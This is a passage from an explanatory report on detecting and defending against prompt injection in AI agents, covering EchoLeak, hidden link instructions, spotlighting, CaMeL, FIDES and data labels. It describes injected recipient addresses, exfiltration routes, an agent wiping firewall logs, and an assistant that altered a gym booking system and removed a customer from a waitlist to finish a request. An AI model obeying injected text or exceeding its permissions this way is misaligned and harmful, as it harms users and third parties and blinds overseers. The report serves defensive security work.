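The trend holds within this collection but is weak evidence about attacks in general. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and many were demonstrations by researchers, who have reasons to make each one more elaborate than the last. The share with at least four stages rose from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the last period, a modest change for such small groups.

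Counting stages also overstates how many chances a defender has to detect an attack. If a defender had an independent 50% chance of noticing each of four stages, the chance of noticing at least one would be about 94%. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack, but its "persistence" was an email in a mailbox, and its "privilege escalation" was Copilot automatically mixing that email with internal material. Neither involved a separate action that would look suspicious in a log. The customer's one good chance was to find the company data in the image address.

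The defenders' argument is much stronger when the injected agent runs ordinary malware. Brodt and colleagues report that in several of the 36 cases, an injection led an agent to run code that installed conventional remote-control software. Security teams have decades of experience detecting such software. A new program and its connections to an unfamiliar server may look suspicious whether an agent or a person started the program.

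### When the agent is allowed to do it

An agent can do harm without breaking an access rule, because it already has permission to use its tools. If the email assistant is allowed to send documents, the mail server will accept a stolen document just as it would accept one the user asked the assistant to send.

In one scenario from the joint guidance, an agent approves purchases. An attacker gains control of a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The system records each action under the agent's trusted identity, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". Giving the agent its own identity doesn't solve this, because the identity in the log is correct.

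As with ATT&CK's ambiguous techniques, detecting prompt injection requires context, and the most useful context is what the user asked for. Suppose an assistant sends 20,000 emails a year and 5 of them contain stolen documents. All 5 go to addresses the company has never written to, as do 5% of the ordinary emails. A rule that flagged new addresses would catch the 5 thefts but also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

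Now suppose the log also contains the user's request. The rule can then ignore any email whose recipient the user mentioned. If that removes 98% of the false alarms and none of the thefts, about 20 false alarms remain, and one alarm in five is correct. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the user's request could be worth storing.

The method depends on people making specific requests that the rule can check, such as "reply to Anna and attach the budget". A request like "deal with my inbox" gives the rule nothing to check, and most of the assistant's legitimate emails would go to people the user never mentioned. Agents are useful partly because they can handle vague requests, so this problem is likely to grow as people delegate more.

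An action that the user didn't approve isn't proof of injection either. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate commented on a news report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. To fulfil that request, the assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes beyond the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list.

A rule for detecting unapproved actions should flag that case, and the gym would want to know about it. But classifying it as an attack and searching for a malicious email would be a mistake. To tell the two kinds of incident apart, an investigator would again have to examine what the model had read.

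### Harm without an unusual action

The example in Microsoft's playbook is a hard case for this approach. A finance analyst receives a link to an article on a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise it. Someone has hidden an instruction in the link, and the tool passes the whole link to the model, which writes an unfairly negative summary. The tool sends no email, runs no code and gives no data to an outsider.

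The analyst might make a bad investment as a result, but every recorded action would look normal, because the analyst only opened an article and the tool only summarised it. Even the news site's log would lack the instruction, because browsers don't send that part of a link to the website. The tool's log of the model's input might contain it, but the company in Microsoft's example never approved the tool, so the company probably doesn't have that log.

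Removing the hidden part of a link would stop this trick, but the same instruction could be in the article itself. Microsoft's suggestion that its monitoring and filtering would ensure that hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries" is therefore too strong. The playbook's investigation step begins when the output shows unusual patterns or bias, so someone or something first has to notice that the summary is unfair. That requires comparing the summary with the article, which can't be done from a record of the tool's actions alone.

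The lemon cake email has the same effect on a smaller scale. A user would probably notice a recipe at the end of a summary, but would be less likely to notice if the summary left out a competitor's lower price.

### Detection after the damage

A log can't record an action until the action has at least begun. A Windows scheduled task may first appear in a log hours before it does any harm. EchoLeak allowed almost no such gap, because the data could leave as soon as the employee's software displayed the answer.

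Some detection methods make this delay unavoidable. Brodt and colleagues list canary tokens, unique markers that defenders put in sensitive data to detect when someone reads or sends it. Their alarms can be very reliable because ordinary work should rarely involve the marked data. But by the time an alarm goes off, the agent has already accessed the data and may have sent it.

A late alarm can still help the company cut off the agent, warn the people affected and look for other victims. If a theft would otherwise continue for weeks, detecting it on the first day prevents most of the loss. Late detection helps much less when the attacker wanted only one payment or one leaked document.

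The agencies recommend human approval before actions such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. This can stop an attack before it does damage, provided the person reads the request carefully. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot only wrote an answer, and other software sent the data out when it loaded the image.

### How an agent's actions do on the three tests

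The results depend on what the attacker makes the agent do.

| Result of the injection | Does a record exist? | Does it differ from ordinary use? | Can the attacker avoid leaving it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware runs on a company laptop | Yes, if the company collects process logs | Often | Only with difficulty |
| The assistant emails a document to a stranger | Yes, in the mail log | Sometimes, if the log includes the recipient and the user's request | Not if the attacker wants it by email |
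| Data leaves through the supplier's servers | Often only in the supplier's logs | Sometimes | Not entirely, but the route can hide it from the customer |
| The assistant slants a summary | Only as text | Not in the record of actions | There is no unusual action to avoid |

The first row is as good as many of ATT&CK's existing cases. The second row, a kind of theft that ATT&CK added in version 20, is similar to ATT&CK's social engineering entry.

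An injected instruction can tell the model not to mention a tool call, but if the application logs each call it carries out, the instruction doesn't remove the log entry. The agencies recommend checking agents' reports against system logs for mismatches.

That advantage disappears if the agent can edit the logs. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

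## Can software record where text came from before the model reads it?

Software can record where each piece of text came from before a model reads it, and an attacker can't change that record by choosing different words. The record is most useful when an agent is about to act. It can show that a recipient's address came from a stranger's email, but not whether the address is wrong or the stranger meant harm.

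The email assistant's software can identify the source of each text until it joins the texts into a single sequence. A developer can preserve this information by having the software store a label alongside each text that records its source. The label remains whether or not the model uses it.

### Marking outside text for the model

The simplest way to use a record of where text came from is to pass it on to the model. Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) called this spotlighting and tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text and tells the model not to obey anything in between. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so "lunch is at noon" becomes "lunch^is^at^noon" and the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the text into a format such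 as base64, which looks like random characters but which a capable model can decode.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents without a defence, between 50% and 60% of the attacks worked. Delimiting cut that by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But the 1,000 test documents all contained variations on one simple attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 handled it well.

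Google later tried a form of spotlighting on Gemini. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking attack phrases into unusual tokens. If so, the benefit came more from garbling the attack than from marking where the text came from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which attackers raised their success rate from near zero to over 90% by adapting to defences inside the prompt.

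A saved copy of a marked prompt would help an investigator see which passages came from outside, but not whether the model had followed any of them.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models, a design that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe in detail. If the user wanted a summary of the newest email, an assistant of this kind would work as follows:

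1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text.
2. It writes a plan: fetch the newest email, have it summarised, show the result.
3. Ordinary software fetches the email and stores it as a variable. The planner sees the variable's name but not its contents.
4. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
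5. The software shows the summary to the user.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, strictly keeps outside text away from the model that plans the actions, so the text can't add a step to the plan. This planner writes the whole plan as a short Python program before any outside text arrives, and a special interpreter runs it. Outside text can still affect which branch of the program runs, but only among branches the planner has already written.

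The split does not stop the lemon cake email from working, because the quarantined model can still follow the stranger's request and put a recipe in the summary without changing the plan.

It also leaves a more serious gap, because a correct plan can still use a value that an attacker supplied, such as an account number or an email address. To close that gap, the software has to track where each value came from.

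### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL labels values with their sources and the people who may read them, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). FIDES, a Microsoft system from the same year as CaMeL, uses similar labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two labels for each piece of data: an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers.

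When a model or tool produces something new, the result takes the stricter label of its inputs. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

$$I(z) = \max\big(I(x), I(y)\big), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

where *I* is 0 for trusted data and 1 for untrusted data, and *R* is the set of people who may read it. A summary of one trusted note and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted, and only people who could read both originals may read it.

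Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. One FIDES policy allows an action with real consequences only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The first policy resembles a principle that David C credits to Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

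FIDES plans step by step rather than all in advance, and it hides a tool result from the planner only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted. If the planner needs a detail from the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, the quarantined model can answer yes or no. The policy may allow the planner to use that answer because a single bit leaves an attacker very little room to give instructions.

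### Sending a file to Anna

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a conference seating plan to a colleague, Anna, at the address in the venue's latest email. The venue is outside the company, and its email is entirely honest. The labels might look like this:

| Value | Origin | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The user | Trusted | Anyone |
| The seating plan | The company's file store | Trusted | The company's staff |
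| The venue's email | An outside sender | Untrusted | The user and the venue |
| Anna's address | The quarantined model, from the venue's email | Untrusted | The user and the venue |

The assistant then prepares the call `send_file(file=seating_plan, recipient=address_1)`. The planner chose the tool and the file after reading only the user's request, so both are trusted. The recipient, `address_1`, is Anna's address and has the same untrusted label as the email.

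Costa and colleagues describe a policy for sending messages that requires a trusted recipient but lets the body of the message contain untrusted text. Nikolaou and colleagues write almost the same rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about a program's whole run. For this example, it would be

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_send\_file} \Rightarrow \text{recipient\_trusted})$$

where **AG** means "at every point on every path through the plan". The call breaks the rule, so the software stops it and either refuses or asks the user. Their system, CaMeLoT, could reject the plan before any tool ran, because the plan already shows that the recipient will come from an email.

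Nikolaou and colleagues also give each rule a name, an identifier, an author and a severity level, in the style of Sigma, a common format for detection rules. The resemblance to ATT&CK's analytic for Windows scheduled tasks is fairly close:

| | Scheduled-task analytic | File-sending rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Someone creates a task, and then a program starts | The agent asks to send a file |
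| Suspicious detail | A hidden or unusual task, or a suspicious account | An untrusted label on the recipient |
| Settings to adjust | Time window, accounts, task names, scrambled commands | Which sources count as trusted |
| Timing | After Windows has created the task | Before the file leaves |
| Record | Numbered Windows and Sysmon events | The agent software's own log, with no shared format |

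An untrusted recipient is a condition with a definite meaning, unlike a classifier's score of 0.8. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype that puts labels in a Model Context Protocol metadata field inside the tool-call request, where a label can apply to a single argument. If the software logged those requests, an analyst could search for every message whose recipient had an untrusted label.

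In this case the alarm would be false, because the address really is Anna's. If an attacker had written the email and supplied their own address, the labels, the tool call and the alarm would have been the same. Probably only the user can tell the two cases apart, by looking at the address.

### How much work the agents still finish

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose 97 harmless tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary GPT-4o agent with no policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against that agent or FIDES.

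Two of the researchers' choices helped produce that perfect score. They labelled as untrusted exactly the fields where AgentDojo puts its attacks, which a developer can't do for a real mailbox. They also reviewed by hand three attacks that AgentDojo's scoring had counted as successful against FIDES, and ruled them out as successes. Their exclusions covered, among other cases, attacks that change some text without changing the agent's actions, such as the lemon cake email.

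The cost shows up in the share of harmless tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

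The paper emphasises that FIDES beat an ordinary agent under the same checks by about 8 points. Someone deciding whether to install FIDES would care more about the 34-point gap between it and an agent with no checks. With a stronger model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". Two reruns from 2026 confirm the security but not the task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that, with one of its three models, CaMeL let through 0.4% of attacks and completed 40.4% of harmless tasks.

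Both papers present rival systems, which completed far more tasks than CaMeL in the same tests, and the first ran CaMeL through an adapter. The researchers had little reason to spend weeks getting the best out of CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, also found that it substantially lowered completion rates. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that several agents share, the rate fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

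CaMeL makes agents less useful, but this loss shrinks as models improve, and so does the measured benefit. In an adapted version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance, and attackers have broken every frontier model in large tests where they could adapt. A company using CaMeL would give up some usefulness now for protection against attacks that no test includes yet. That seems worthwhile for an agent that makes payments, but not for one that only writes summaries.

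Newer designs try to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) drops the split between planner and reader and gets security and usefulness comparable to CaMeL's. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records a separate origin for each argument of a tool call and lost at most three points of usefulness on full benchmarks. However, the tested version can restore calls that one of its checks has blocked, and the formal guarantee applies only to a stricter version. Results on AgentDojo may also overstate how useful defended agents are. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a harder benchmark, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each defence tested on it than it did alone.

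Tracking where text came from also takes more computation. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. A FIDES-style design added 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

### Labels that spread too far

Labels stay exact as long as ordinary software only copies values. When a model rewrites text, nobody can be certain which inputs shaped which words, so the safe choice is to give the output the labels of all its inputs.

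Researchers call the result label creep. An assistant without hidden variables might read one outside email and treat everything it does for the rest of the session as untrusted. The rule would then fire on every message the assistant tried to send, so its alarms would not distinguish attacks from ordinary messages. Microsoft lists label creep among the limitations of its own version of FIDES.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread between agents that share a task. Their labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted text would spread by the same rule. With five working agents, 20 tool calls and four sources of sensitive data, the label reached about 5 percentage points more of the calls when everything went through a central agent than when the agents were connected directly.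 Adding agents reduced the spread, though no layout eliminated it, and the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a tool call and drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) did this with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which removed half of the label creep and let no attack through its integrity policy. Its miss rate was 3.9% of the agent's runs. That may be a good trade-off, but it gives up some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

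### Labels that go missing

In the opposite failure, untrusted text loses its label. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The researchers put an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack.

The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated any request from the coordinator as coming from its user. The third agent's planner read the planted instruction and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Every agent followed its own rules, but the coordinator's request did not carry the label marking the text as untrusted.

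Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded against it in their tests, though it scored 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL on AssetOpsBench. *SPA* (2026) addresses a similar loss over time by keeping labels from one user query to the next, so untrusted text that an agent saved last week is still labeled untrusted today.

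### Trusted sources and honest strangers

Labels also depend on the decision about which sources to trust. GitHub's server for AI agents, in the version that Microsoft describes, labels files and issues from public code repositories untrusted and those from private repositories trusted. This is sensible, since strangers can't normally write to a private repository. But if an employee copies a customer's bug report into a private repository, the report is labeled trusted, along with any instructions in it. The same thing happens when a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat.

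A developer could respond by trusting less, but then the agent would refuse more legitimate work. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as pay a bill. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, and Costa and colleagues count such failures as intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may have good reason to follow outside documentation, and suggests looser labels for documents with a verified signature. A signature would help with a known supplier's manual, but it would do little for the conference venue, which is honest yet new to the company.

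### Labels as evidence

Few agents produce this record today. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). It is experimental and works only in Python. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has experimental support for selected tools. There is no agreed format for the labels yet, but Microsoft wants to propose one in the Model Context Protocol.

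By default, FIDES keeps an audit log of every call it blocks or sends for approval. Microsoft also documents a dry-run mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can see what a policy would have stopped. A security team could use that mode purely as a detector. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's run afterwards to trace which sources influenced which actions.

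An untrusted label alone is almost useless as a sign of an attack, because every email from outside has one. An untrusted value in a sensitive field, such as a recipient or an account number, is rarer. The FIDES results give a rough idea of how much rarer. Turning on the policy checks lowered FIDES's completion of harmless tasks from about 61% to 50%, so the checks made roughly one harmless task in ten fail. If they also caught every attack, the likelihood ratio would be about 10. It could well be lower, because an agent can sometimes finish a task after a blocked call, and that false alarm wouldn't count as a failure. The best text classifier had a ratio of 82 on AgentDojo, but that was for single tool results rather than whole tasks.

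Labels do much better against attackers who try to avoid them, because ordinary software attaches the labels before any model reads the text, and rewording the text doesn't change them. An attacker who wants the seating plan has to get their own address into the recipient field. The address will arrive there labeled untrusted unless the label is lost or a trusted source passes the address on.

The injection in the lemon cake email doesn't need a sensitive field. The email's summary would be labelled untrusted, but so would an accurate summary of any other outside email. If the assistant had summarised 40 emails at once and the user complained about the recipe, a detailed enough label could at least identify the 40 emails to search.
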